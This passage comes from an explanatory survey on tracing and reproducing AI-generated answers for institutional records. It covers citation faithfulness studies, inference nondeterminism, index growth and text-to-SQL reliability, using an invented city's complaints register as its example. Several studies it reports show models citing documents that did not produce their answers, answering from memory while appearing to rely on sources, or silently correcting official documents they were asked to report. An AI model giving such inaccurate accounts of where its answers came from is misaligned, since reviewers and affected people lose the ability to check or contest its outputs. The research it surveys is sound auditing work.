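Abbas and colleagues also tried automatic checkers that judge whether a passage supports a statement, which is the standard way to verify citations. The checkers did no better than chance at identifying answers the model had given from memory. The researchers attribute this to the model selecting a passage that agrees with what it wrote from memory. That explanation does not quite fit their own test, in which the altered passages contradicted those answers and the checkers failed to detect it. In ordinary use, though, the cited passage usually agrees with the answer, and when it does, even a perfect check of support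 cannot show where the answer came from.

### Removing a document

A third approach is to remove one document, generate the answer again and compare the two versions. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, built a system that does this for each retrieved document in turn and computes an influence score between 0 and 1. Differences in the answer's wording make up 80% of the score and differences in its list of citations the other 20%. A document counts as influential if its score reaches a threshold, normally the median score for that question. Each document then receives one of four verdicts, depending on whether it was influential and whether the model cited it.

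| | Score at or above the threshold | Score below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Model cited the document | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Model did not cite it | Uncited influential | Low influence |

In their worked example, the model was asked whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It received ten documents, correctly identified both men as American and cited the two expected documents. An ordinary citation check would find nothing wrong. ProvenAI classified one of the cited documents as used and the other as a hallucinated citation. It classified seven of the eight uncited documents as influential and one as having low influence. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American film-makers may have reinforced the answer.

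The label "hallucinated citation" is misleading here, because the document exists and supports the answer. The scores also don't clearly show that it had little influence. The mean score for the example was 0.97 out of 1. If ten documents average 0.97, none can have scored much below 0.7, so removing even the "hallucinated" one must have changed the answer's wording or citations considerably. It received the label because other documents scored higher. A high score could also reflect either a new conclusion or a paraphrase of the old one. The example illustrates the method well, but it is weak evidence that the model did not use the second document.

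Faizan and Alharthi used a model with only 3 billion parameters, and they ran the removal test only on selected examples. Testing ten documents requires 11 answers to each question, so they switched the test off for their full run of 7,405 questions. They therefore have no figure for how often cited documents had little influence. The full run does show that citing the right documents doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The model averaged 71.6% on a score for citing the expected documents but answered only 53.5% of the questions correctly.

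Removal has a further weakness when documents repeat each other, as institutional records often do. If a decision letter and a case summary both state that the city upheld a complaint, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both may appear to have had no influence. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that a model's memory can hide a passage's influence in the same way. Abbas and colleagues used removal scores to identify answers that came from memory and did only somewhat better than chance. A database avoids this difficulty because it can compute the provenance of a result from the query itself.

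### How citations form inside a model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause in the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model for the capital of Uganda, once with a document stating that it is Kampala and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to begin a citation.

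Early in its calculations, the model appeared to mark "Uganda" as a name appearing in both the document and the question. Changing the internal values at that word in the question could restore or remove the citation. The values at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers would have expected if the citation depended on how the model found the answer. They concluded that a model may produce the citation through a separate process that relies heavily on matching names.

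This would help explain why a few planted words can attract a citation. But van Dort and Heuss studied one model with one document at a time and did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they could not establish that answering and citing are separate processes.

A model's use of memory is not necessarily a warning sign. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) found that correct citations in two Llama models came with stronger activity in the parts of the network that researchers associate with stored knowledge. They suggest that the model may be using what it remembers to confirm what it reads. If so, an answer may sometimes come from both memory and a document, rather than one or the other.

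An official could also ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) examines such replies in four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In the main experiment, replacing the document after the model had answered never changed its reply about the source. Replacing the internal state that the model had stored while answering changed the reply in every case tested. The reply therefore draws on a trace of the earlier calculation, not on a new comparison between the answer and the document.

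This makes the question worth asking, but Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that the replies are generally accurate. They included only cases in which the model's original reply matched what they expected. Timing also matters for an investigation, because pasting an old answer into a new conversation without the original documents does not recreate the state on which the first reply would have depended.

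### Tests of newer commercial models

The planting, fact-changing and removal experiments used Command R+ or open models with at most 14 billion parameters, all much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. Abbas and colleagues note that closed models do not expose the word probabilities that their automatic detectors need. But the basic tests need only control of the documents and the ability to ask the question again, so an institution that runs its own retrieval system can plant words, change a date or remove a file even if a supplier owns the model.

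Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, ran a related experiment on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. They saved its web searches, chose pairs of retrieved pages that supported the same fact, changed only the order of the two pages or the presentation of one, and had the model write its final answer again. Rewriting a page from continuous prose into headings and lists increased its citations by an average of half a citation per answer. The rewriting also changed some of the wording, so layout may not explain the whole effect.

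Selvam and Ghosh measured which page received credit, not which one influenced the answer. When they regenerated answers with nothing changed, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed. A planting test on a model with this much random variation would therefore need several runs of each question, both with and without the copied words. Khan and Bhuyan could assume a control rate of zero only because their models always chose the most probable token.

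Other tests of recent models use the word "faithfulness" for something different. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, Michaels and Johnson (2026) measured "citation faithfulness" as the share of claims that another AI model judged the cited papers to support, which is correctness as Wallat and colleagues define it. They gave GPT-5.5 Thinking and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking ten scientific papers per question. The two models scored 0.417 and 0.528, compared with 0.741 for a simpler retrieval system built on the open model Gemma-4-31B.

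Michaels and Johnson conclude that the frontier models mostly answered from memory. Their scores cannot establish this, because they did not test whether altering or removing papers changed the answers. The models may instead have combined the papers in ways that the judge did not recognise as supported. The comparison covered only 47 questions and relied on a single judge that nobody had calibrated against people. It does show that citing relevant papers does not ensure that they support the claims. Claude Opus 4.7 cited only papers that the organisers considered relevant, yet the judge found little more than half of its claims supported.

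*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) found a similar gap in answers about videos. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash both answered 86.0% of the questions correctly on one test, but Pro's citation score was 41.8 and Flash's was 56.9. The paper also attributes the stronger model's low score to answering from memory. Again, this explanation is plausible, and someone could test it by changing what the video shows.

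### Checking a claim and explaining an answer

A correct citation is enough for many purposes. *Citation Failure* (2025) treats corroboration as the purpose of citations, and people often cite for that purpose too. An official may write down a rule from memory and then look up the section number, and nobody objects if the section matches what she wrote. Likewise, if a system states that the city upheld a complaint and links to the decision letter, a reader can check the claim by opening the letter, whether or not the system used it to produce the answer.

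A model is also less likely to have memorized the contents of private records. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Abbas and colleagues tested, 13.2% of answers came from memory when the model could produce the fact without any documents, compared with 2.9% when it could not. Details of a complaint about one care home probably never appeared in a model's training data, so 2.9% is the better guide for such records, although it was measured on public facts.

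General rules are riskier because a model can state them from memory. Suppose most cities allow 28 days to appeal against a decision, and a model gives this figure from memory and cites the city's own policy, which also says 28 days. The citation is correct, so readers have no reason to complain. If the city then shortens the period to 21 days, the model may still answer 28 and cite the new policy. A reader who opens the policy will notice the mistake, but one who has already checked the same answer ten times may not bother. Changing the number in a test copy of the policy would have shown beforehand that the model was answering from memory.

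An institution sometimes needs to know what a record says even if the record is wrong. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet failed to accurately report roughly one in three official-sounding documents that contradicted what it had learned. Someone investigating the West Midlands Police report, for example, would need a summary that includes the nonexistent West Ham match, preferably with a warning, because silently correcting the report would hide the error under investigation.

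Faithfulness matters most when somebody asks why the system gave an answer. The system might describe a care home as unsafe and cite a decision letter that upholds a complaint about staffing. The letter may support the description, but the model may have used the word "unsafe" because the search also returned an inspection report that the inspectors later withdrew. The home's manager could read the cited letter without learning that the report had affected the answer. To find out whether it had, a reviewer would need every passage the model received, cited or not, and would have to rerun the question without the withdrawn report.

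## Experiments on repeating a question after the collection grows

Rerunning a question with one document removed shows that document's influence only if the answer would otherwise have stayed the same, and often it would not have. Suppose an official asks the invented city's system about care home 112 in March and again in September and gets two different answers. The software may have picked different words at random, or the server may have rounded its calculations differently. The supplier may have replaced the model. The city may have rebuilt the index, for example with a new embedding model, or somebody may have added, changed or removed documents. An auditor who has only the two answers cannot tell which of these happened.

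Random choice is the easiest of these to control. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random, favouring the more probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw varies, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, the operator can fix the seed, a number that determines the random draws. Either method should produce the same text every time, but in practice the text still varies.

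### How other people's requests change an answer

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why a model can give different answers to the same question. Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so the result of an addition may be rounded. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 23.4 becomes 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

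A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. To save time, the server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the batch's size. The number of other people using the server can therefore change the order of the additions and the last digits of the result. An identical batch would produce identical numbers, but no user controls what else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, pointed out that the usual calculations for generating text don't depend on which processor finishes first. Many engineers had thought that this unpredictable order caused the differences.

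A difference in the last digits changes the text only if two tokens are almost equally probable. After that, the texts can differ more and more, because the model bases each new token on the ones before it. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to computing routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

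Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are true, so an auditor might ignore that difference. Other differences matter more. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%).

### The cost of repeatable text

The replacement routines are slower. In the lab's speed test, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with ordinary software and 55 seconds with the repeatable version. Improving one routine cut this to 42 seconds, about 62% longer than with the ordinary software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

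Average figures can obscure a large slowdown for other users. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling 11 requests, only one of which needed repeatable output. That request forced the whole batch onto the slower routines and cut the server's throughput by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why operators have mostly reserved repeatable-output modes for debugging and verification.

Newer methods reduce the slowdown. Xin and colleagues found that the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, another open-source program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal, while their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *CoRun* (2026) controls the size of the calculations instead of replacing every routine, and generated 15% to 324% more text than the batch-invariant approach in the same time.

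An institution that runs an open model on its own machines can already turn on repeatable output, but it should test the feature first. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang on two models, varying the batch, how the server split up the prompt, and whether it reused earlier calculations. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode produced identical numbers in every comparison, and SGLang's did so with one of two attention routines (attention is the part of the calculation that relates tokens to each other). With Gemma-3-4B, both programs produced some mismatches with either routine.

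vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 and a Gemma 2 model but no Gemma 3, so the failures are less surprising than they look. Qin and colleagues also compared the model's raw scores for every possible next token, which can differ slightly without changing a word. Their own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

### Models that a supplier runs

Customers who use a model over the internet cannot replace the server's routines. OpenAI has offered a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when the company alters how its servers do the calculations, which may happen a few times a year. When the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, OpenAI says outputs will mostly be identical, and Microsoft warns its customers that some variation is still not uncommon.

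Some of these controls are disappearing. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reported that the company had marked the seed setting as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface (*Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*). OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, tells developers that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, so users of that model can't set it to zero.

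The model itself may also be withdrawn. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists the model's launch date on Amazon's cloud service as 16 April 2026 and its earliest possible withdrawal date as 16 April 2027. If someone challenges a decision two years after it was made, the institution may no longer be able to run the model it used.

### Repeated questions about bank filings

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), who work at IBM, measured how often five models gave identical outputs when they repeated a financial task. In one task, a RAG system answered questions from the 2024 annual filings of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. In another, the models wrote SQL queries for a small invented database. In a third, they summarised information for clients, and the results were close to those for SQL. The researchers ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times,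 for 480 runs in total. The table shows the share of identical outputs.

| Model | RAG, temperature 0 | RAG, temperature 0.2 | SQL, temperature 0 | SQL, temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.0% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3% | 25.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 31.3% |

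Four of the five models wrote the same SQL every time, even with some randomness. This makes sense because a short query in a formal language leaves less room for variation than a paragraph of prose. But with only 16 runs, a score of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as about 81%.

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for regulated work, because they attribute the variation to the design of larger models. Their experiment doesn't establish that cause, because they didn't replace the server's computing routines. Thinking Machines Lab did so with a model about twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B, and vLLM now lists GPT-OSS-120B among the models it has tested for repeatable output. The poor scores may therefore be due more to the service that ran the model than to the model itself.

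A small model may also repeat a mistake. A system that always answered "ten" when the city's register contained 37 upheld complaints would score 100% on this test. Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they measured repeatability, not correctness.

One of their precautions is useful with a model of any size. If two passages have equal scores, the search software may return them in either order, which changes the model's prompt. The researchers sorted passages by score, then by section of the filing, then by fixed identification number, so that tied passages always appeared in the same order.

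### Searching the same index again

The search step is easier to repeat than the writing step, at least under controlled conditions. Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, built several types of index from the same stored embeddings, with fixed seeds, and ran the same queries five times. Every run returned the same documents in the same order. This held for approximate indexes, which save time by comparing the question with only some of the documents, and for a collection spread over four machines. Three embedding models also produced identical numbers when run repeatedly on the same text with the same settings.

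They then tested what happens when a collection grows. They indexed about 7,920 documents, ran 100 queries, added about 1,980 more documents and ran the queries again. On average, about 80% of the original top 50 documents were still in the top 50. The new documents had pushed the others off the list without changing the order of those that remained.

The figure of 80% mainly reflects how many documents the researchers added. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged collection. If they were as relevant on average as the old ones, they would take about ten of the 50 places and leave 40 for the old ones. By the same reasoning, a city whose complaints file grew by a quarter in a year could expect to lose about two of the ten chunks it used to retrieve for a typical question. It would lose more for a question about a home with many new complaints.

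Replacing the embedding model changed the results more than adding documents did. In a separate test on 5,000 documents, any two of the three embedding models had 43% to 54% of their top 50 results in common. A supplier that upgrades an embedding model could therefore change about half of what the system retrieves, even if no records changed.

Live services can be much less stable. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, put 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, which writes answers from Reddit posts, and repeated each question twice at intervals of about five hours. For questions drawn from large communities, 41.8% of pairs of answers used exactly the same source posts, compared with 24.6% for smaller communities.

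For questions from large communities, the text was nearly identical in 89.6% of pairs with identical sources, but in only one of 8,657 pairs with different sources. Goyal and colleagues concluded that almost all the variation came from the search. They could not see inside the system, and new posts or votes may have changed the collection between runs. Their finding is compatible with the laboratory tests, but it shows that an institution can't assume a commercial search will return the same results twice within a day.

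### A collection grown from one part to seven

*Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) measured how much a growing collection changes the answers themselves, which none of the experiments above does. It used 400 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set based on anonymised search queries. The system searched FineWeb, a large collection of web pages divided into seven parts. It could search only one part in the first state and all seven in the last. For each question it retrieved eight documents and gave up to 1,200 characters of each to the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model, prompt, search method and settings stayed the same.

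The researchers asked each question twice in each state of the collection, because the model's answer might change even if the collection didn't. They retrieved and saved the documents beforehand, so both attempts used the same evidence. Another DeepSeek call, given no information about which state the answers came from, then judged whether each pair gave the same fact.

For each question, *w* is the agreement between the two answers from the same state, averaged over the two states, and *c* is the average agreement over the four pairs of answers from different states. The effect of the larger collection is *w* − *c*, averaged over all questions. One question was about the name of Darth Vader's Star Destroyer. The system answered *Devastator* both times when it searched one part and *Executor*, a different ship, both times when it searched seven parts. Here *w* is 1 and *c* is 0, so *w* −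 *c* is 1 for this question.

Now suppose a system answers A both times in the first state, and A then B in the second. The answers agree fully in the first state and not at all in the second, so *w* is ½. Two of the four pairs across the states agree, so *c* is also ½ and the score is 0. Someone who asked only once in each state might have got A and then B, and attributed the change to the larger collection. Under this score, the difference counts as ordinary variation.

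Across all 400 questions, 21.125% of answer pairs disagreed when one answer came from before the expansion and the other from after it, compared with 10.875% when both came from the same state of the collection. The difference is 10.25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 13.4). An auditor who asked each question once before the expansion and once after it would have attributed about twice as much change to the new documents as they caused. Comparing exact wording would have been even more misleading, because 74.75% of pairs differed in wording even when the collection had not changed.

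Accuracy, measured as the share of answers that matched a reference answer, fell by only 1.5 points. In 800 comparisons between the two states, 46 answers stopped matching and 34 began to match, a net loss of 12. Another 155 changed from one non-matching answer to a different one, which could not affect accuracy. These counts include ordinary variation, and a correct but wordy answer could fail to match. Even so, an office that monitored only average accuracy would have seen a small decline and missed most of the changes.

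For 40 of the 400 questions, the system gave the same fact twice in the first state and a different fact twice in the last. These stable reversals account for 10 of the 10.25 points. In 35 of them, none of the four answers matched the reference, so the change did not affect the accuracy score. Stable reversals are particularly awkward for an institution because a member of staff who repeats the question to check the answer will get the same one again and may trust it more. Some changes were improvements. When asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*, the system twice gave a "don't know" response, then correctly named Polly Walker when it could search all seven parts.

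The researchers repeated the experiment with 200 quiz questions from the TriviaQA dataset and ran 100 of the original questions on a second DeepSeek model.

| Test | Questions | Disagreement due to the larger collection | Stable reversals | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, V4-Flash | 400 | 10.25 points | 40 | −1.50 points |
| TriviaQA, V4-Flash | 200 | 2.125 points | 5 | +1.25 points |
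| Natural Questions, V4-Pro | 100 | 8.75 points | 6 | +3.00 points |

The TriviaQA effect is much smaller, and its 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 4.5 points. Accuracy rose in two of the tests and fell in the third, while answers changed in all three. Because a DeepSeek model had judged answers from DeepSeek models, Ning and Li had an OpenAI model judge the answers to 50 questions again. It agreed with the first judge on 95.7% of the pairs, but no person checked the judgments.

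### From web pages to institutional records

These figures can't predict what would happen in the city's complaints office. FineWeb consists of general web text, and few archives grow sevenfold between two questions. Growth from one part to three still produced an effect of 7.9 points on Natural Questions, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the largest expansion. But the researchers always added the parts in the same order, and other documents might have had a different effect.

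The model may also have relied partly on what it learned in training. On average, only 1.19 of the eight documents retrieved in the first state were also retrieved in the last, yet 79% of pairs of answers across the two states agreed. The model was also slightly more accurate with no documents (17.6%) than with all seven parts (15.1%). It had probably learned some of the answers in training, which would keep them stable when the documents changed. It would not have learned about private complaints that way, so replacing the documents might change more answers. But a search for a particular decision letter will probably find it however many others the city adds.

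An institution can measure the effect on its own records. Ning and Li recommend treating a rebuilt index like a new software version and comparing answers from before and after the change, asking each question at least twice. The city could keep a few hundred test questions for this and use SQL to check the answers that are counts. It would then have to decide which changes matter, since a new complaint should change some answers.

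### Keeping the evidence and the date

An institution that cannot reproduce an answer's wording can still keep the passages given to the model. Khatchadourian and Franco recorded the version of the collection and the passages behind each output so that a reviewer could examine an answer months later, even if the source documents had changed. For the city, ten chunks of 800 tokens come to roughly 30 kilobytes of text per answer. A reviewer could see that the chunks contained ten upheld complaints, which would explain the answer "ten" even if the supplier had since withdrawn the model.

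The saved passages would not show the 27 complaints that the search missed. To find them, the reviewer needs the collection as it stood on the day of the question. A structured query has the same problem because a live database also changes. For example, the official's count fell from 37 to 36 after an appeal.

Rauber and Parsons recommend keeping dated versions of entries, which solves this problem for a database. A query for the position on 3 March uses only the entries valid on that date, so it returns 37 again, while the same query for today returns 36.

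The city could date its chunks in the same way and restrict a repeated search to those that were current in March. It would also have to keep the old embeddings, because a new embedding model would rank the chunks differently. If it also saved the embedding of the official's question, it could repeat the search even after the supplier withdrew the embedding model. With an approximate index, it is safest to keep a copy of the index itself, since the software's search shortcuts depend on how it built the index. Daily copies would be expensive for a large archive, but the city would need a new copy only when the index changed.

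## Letting the model write the database query

If a count comes from a database, an institution doesn't need old copies of an index to reproduce it. In text-to-SQL, an official types a question in ordinary language, a language model uses the question and a description of the tables to write a structured query, and the database runs it. The database does the counting, and the query remains as evidence of what was counted.

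The model's work ends once it has written the query. A reviewer with the saved query and dated entries can get the same count without the model, so it matters much less whether the model would write the same query a second time.

### The wrong date column

Suppose that in March 2026 an official asks the invented city's system how many complaints about care home 112 the city upheld in 2025. If the model writes the query that a trained colleague would have written, the database returns 37. But the register also has a column for the date on which each complaint arrived, and the model could write this instead:

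```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM complaints
WHERE home_id = 112
  AND outcome = 'upheld'
  AND received BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31';
```

This query returns 34. It leaves out six complaints that the city received in 2024 and upheld in 2025, and it adds three that the city received in 2025 and upheld early in 2026.

The error is repeatable, because the same query on the same data will always return 34. Anyone who reads SQL and knows what the official asked can find the error, since the query has `received` where it should have `decided`. The official sees only a plausible number, perhaps in a sentence saying that the city upheld 34 complaints in 2025. If she asks for a list, she may notice three decisions dated 2026, but the list won't include the six complaints the query missed.

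### Questions from hospital staff

Hospitals keep patients' records in databases with many tables, and staff need special training to go beyond the predefined searches. In *EHRSQL*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) used questions from hospital staff to build a test of text-to-SQL, the task of turning a plain-language question into a database query. They asked employees of Konyang University Hospital in South Korea, including doctors, nurses and insurance reviewers, what they would ask an AI speaker with access to the structured records. The 222 valid respondents supplied 1,742 questions without having seen how the database was organised.

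The researchers merged duplicates, added variants and arrived at 230 question templates. For 174 of them, four graduate students spent five months writing SQL for two public databases of patient records. They had to make many assumptions, such as which column corresponded to a medical event. Time columns appeared in 93.2% of the queries, compared with 12.7% in Spider, an older general test.

The other 56 templates had no answer in the databases. Some required outside medical knowledge, such as which medication to avoid during a procedure. Others required information the tables did not hold, such as the date of a patient's next visit. A model can often write a query for such a question anyway, and the database will return a result.

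A system should therefore refuse some questions. *EHRSQL* scores it on both precision, the share of attempted questions it got right, and recall, the share of answerable questions it got right. The baseline was T5, a small model by current standards, which refused when its uncertainty at any point in the query passed a threshold.

With no refusals, T5 had a precision of 64.0% and a recall of 95.4% on one of the databases, where a third of the test questions were unanswerable. Allowing refusals raised precision to 88.8% and lowered recall to 91.1%. However, the researchers had set the refusal threshold knowing what share of the questions were unanswerable, which a real office would not know. A method that did not use this knowledge reached a precision of only 75.0%.

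### The price of a wrong answer

*Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest whose scoring specified how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal, which precision and recall do not. A system earned 1 point for a correct answer or for refusing an unanswerable question, and 0 for refusing an answerable one. It lost *c* points for a wrong answer or for attempting an unanswerable question. The final score was the average across questions, expressed as a percentage.

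The main ranking used *c* = 10. Suppose a question is certain to be answerable and a system has a probability *p* of getting it right. Answering earns *p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average and refusing earns 0, so answering is better only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. In general, the system should answer only when *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*).

Eight teams completed the contest, which had 1,167 test questions. The table shows four of the teams, along with the score for refusing every question. The number of wrong answers can be calculated from the difference between the scores with and without a penalty.

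| System | *c* = 0 | *c* = 10 | *c* = 1,167 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 88.17 | 81.32 | −711.83 | 8 |
| PromptMind | 82.6 | 74.89 | −817.4 | 9 |
| AIRI NLP | 68.89 | 44.04 | −2,831.11 | 29 |
| Project PRIMUS | 14.14 | −713.37 | About −84,900 | 849 |
| Refusing every question | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

The winners gave only eight wrong answers, but they refused 130 questions that the database could have answered. PromptMind released a query only when three models agreed. Under the harshest penalty, a single mistake outweighs all the correct answers, and every team did worse than a system that refused everything. Few offices would hold their own staff to that standard. But an institution still has to choose a value for the penalty, *c*, and it should surely be higher for a count that might lead to a care home closing than for one in a newsletter.

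These results come from 2024 models, and the winners had trained theirs partly on guesses about which questions were unanswerable. The organisers doubted that such methods, when applied to the test questions, would suit a live system. More recent scores don't measure the same thing. *CBR-to-SQL* (2026) uses the contest's questions but leaves out refusal. *Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces 633 harder tasks about hospital records. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, scored 85.5% on the easy ones and 67.2% on the hard ones.

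Refusal also depends on the system identifying its doubtful answers. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compares two ways of scoring confidence on 983 answers to Spider questions, 92.6% of which were correct. One method withheld 49.0% of the correct answers, while the other withheld 8.8%. Of the answers the second method released, 95.7% were correct, so an office using it would still receive about one wrong answer in every 23.

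### Benchmarks with faulty reference answers

The best-known general test is BIRD, which has 12,751 questions about 95 databases, many with messy real-world values. A program runs the model's query and a human-written reference query, then compares the results. According to BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, data engineers and database students scored 92.96%, while the best system in July 2024 scored 71.83%. In 2026, Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL...* reported a top leaderboard score of 82% and scores in the mid-80s for general-purpose models such as Claude Fable 5.

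A specialised model has since matched the human score. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) trained the open model Kimi-K2.6 on 2,500 examples that SQL experts had checked. The trained model scored 92.97% on a corrected set of 498 BIRD questions when it wrote 16 queries for each question and took the most common result. The human score comes from a different set of questions, so the comparison is approximate.

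Spider 2.0 is closer to the databases of a large organisation, which may have more than 1,000 columns. An early system built on OpenAI's o1-preview scored 23.58% on the Spider 2.0-Snow version. By May 2026, the top score on the leaderboard on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* page was 90.31%.

However, many of the reference queries behind such scores are wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) had an AI agent flag suspicious examples and SQL experts review them. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD's smaller development set and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries. These figures include ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries, and Jin and Zhu examined a version of Spider 2.0-Snow from before the Spider team updated its queries in October 2025.

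One BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query uses a column that also counts kindergarten. A Spider query about the weather swaps longitude and latitude. To see how much such errors matter, researchers corrected 100 BIRD examples and retested 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. An institution choosing a product from the original leaderboard could easily have picked the wrong one.

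The audit also weakens the argument that a reader of SQL will catch a bad query. BIRD used double-blind annotation and expert review, but the kindergarten error survived both. That error is very similar to the city's, since both queries run properly and use a real column that is nearly the right one.

Checking the result against a known answer can also miss an error. Zhu and Choi found that, in one training run, 32.8% of the queries credited with a correct result were not equivalent to the reference query. In one example, a query averaged the prices of individual books instead of the totals of a customer's orders. The result was right only because each order contained one book. The city's wrong query would likewise pass a test on any year in which the city decided every complaint in the year it arrived.

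### Judgments about free text

Even a perfect SQL query can't count the complaints about residents who had too little to drink, because the register has no column for that. *Text2SQL is Not Enough* (Biswal, Patel and colleagues, 2024) proposed table-augmented generation (TAG) for such questions. A model turns the request *R* into a query *Q*, the database runs *Q* and returns a table *T*, and a model writes the answer *A* from *R* and *T*. The query may itself call a language model on each row.

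Their example is a request to summarise the reviews of the highest-grossing romance film considered a classic. The database selects the romances and ranks them by revenue, and a model judges which ones are classics. The query returns the reviews of *Titanic*, which the model summarises.

The researchers rewrote 80 BIRD questions so that they required either outside knowledge or a judgment about text, such as which comments were the most sarcastic. Ordinary text-to-SQL correctly answered at most 20% of any type of question. A RAG system that fetched ten rows answered none correctly. TAG answered 55% correctly, but people who knew the tables had written its queries by hand, so the experiment did not test whether a model could write them. The model was Llama 3.1 70B, and newer models would probably do better with every method.

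For the city, the database could select all 37 upheld complaints, a model could classify each description by whether it concerned drinking water, and the database could count those that did. The model would then process all 37 complaints instead of the ten that ranked highest. If the city saved the 37 decisions, a reviewer could change one without redoing the rest.

Snowflake, BigQuery and Databricks now let analysts call a language model from inside an SQL query, for example to classify or filter text. In *Spider 2.0-AIFunc*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write such queries for Snowflake. The best of ten models, Claude Opus 4.6, got 70.3% of 465 tasks right. Many failures were errors in ordinary parts of the query, such as a wrong column or a missing condition.

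These queries are less repeatable than ordinary SQL, because a model's outputs can vary even at temperature zero and Snowflake may replace the model. Liu and colleagues therefore reran the reference query whenever they tested a model's query, instead of relying on stored reference results. They also discarded tasks whose results varied between runs. A city can't discard questions whose answers vary. It would have to save the model's decision on each row, because rerunning the same query on the same complaints next year might give a different count.

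### Fewer answers that are easier to review

Plain text-to-SQL produces a query that a reviewer can check, but it can answer a narrower range of questions. It is usually a good choice for a figure that will go into a report or a decision, because a reviewer can settle a dispute about the figure by reading a few lines. A query on the fields alone is of little use for a question such as what residents' families are most worried about, and the passages a RAG system selects may be a better place to start.

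A system can offer both retrieval and database queries if it makes clear which method produced each answer. Silently switching to retrieval when it can't write a query is dangerous, because the official would then get "ten" and "37" in the same confident prose. It is more helpful to refuse and explain why. *Query Carefully* (2025) describes an interface to a cancer research database that shows the SQL, the resulting table and a short answer. When the interface can't answer, it explains why and how the user might change the question.

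### Showing the query in plain language

Showing the SQL does little to help an official who can't read it. *DBMSs Should Talk Back Too* (2009) proposed translating the query into ordinary language so that the person who asked could check it. For the city's wrong query, the restatement might be "upheld complaints about home 112 that the city received in 2025". The system must generate the restatement from the query alone, preferably with fixed templates, because a model that also sees the question might repeat what the official asked and hide the error.

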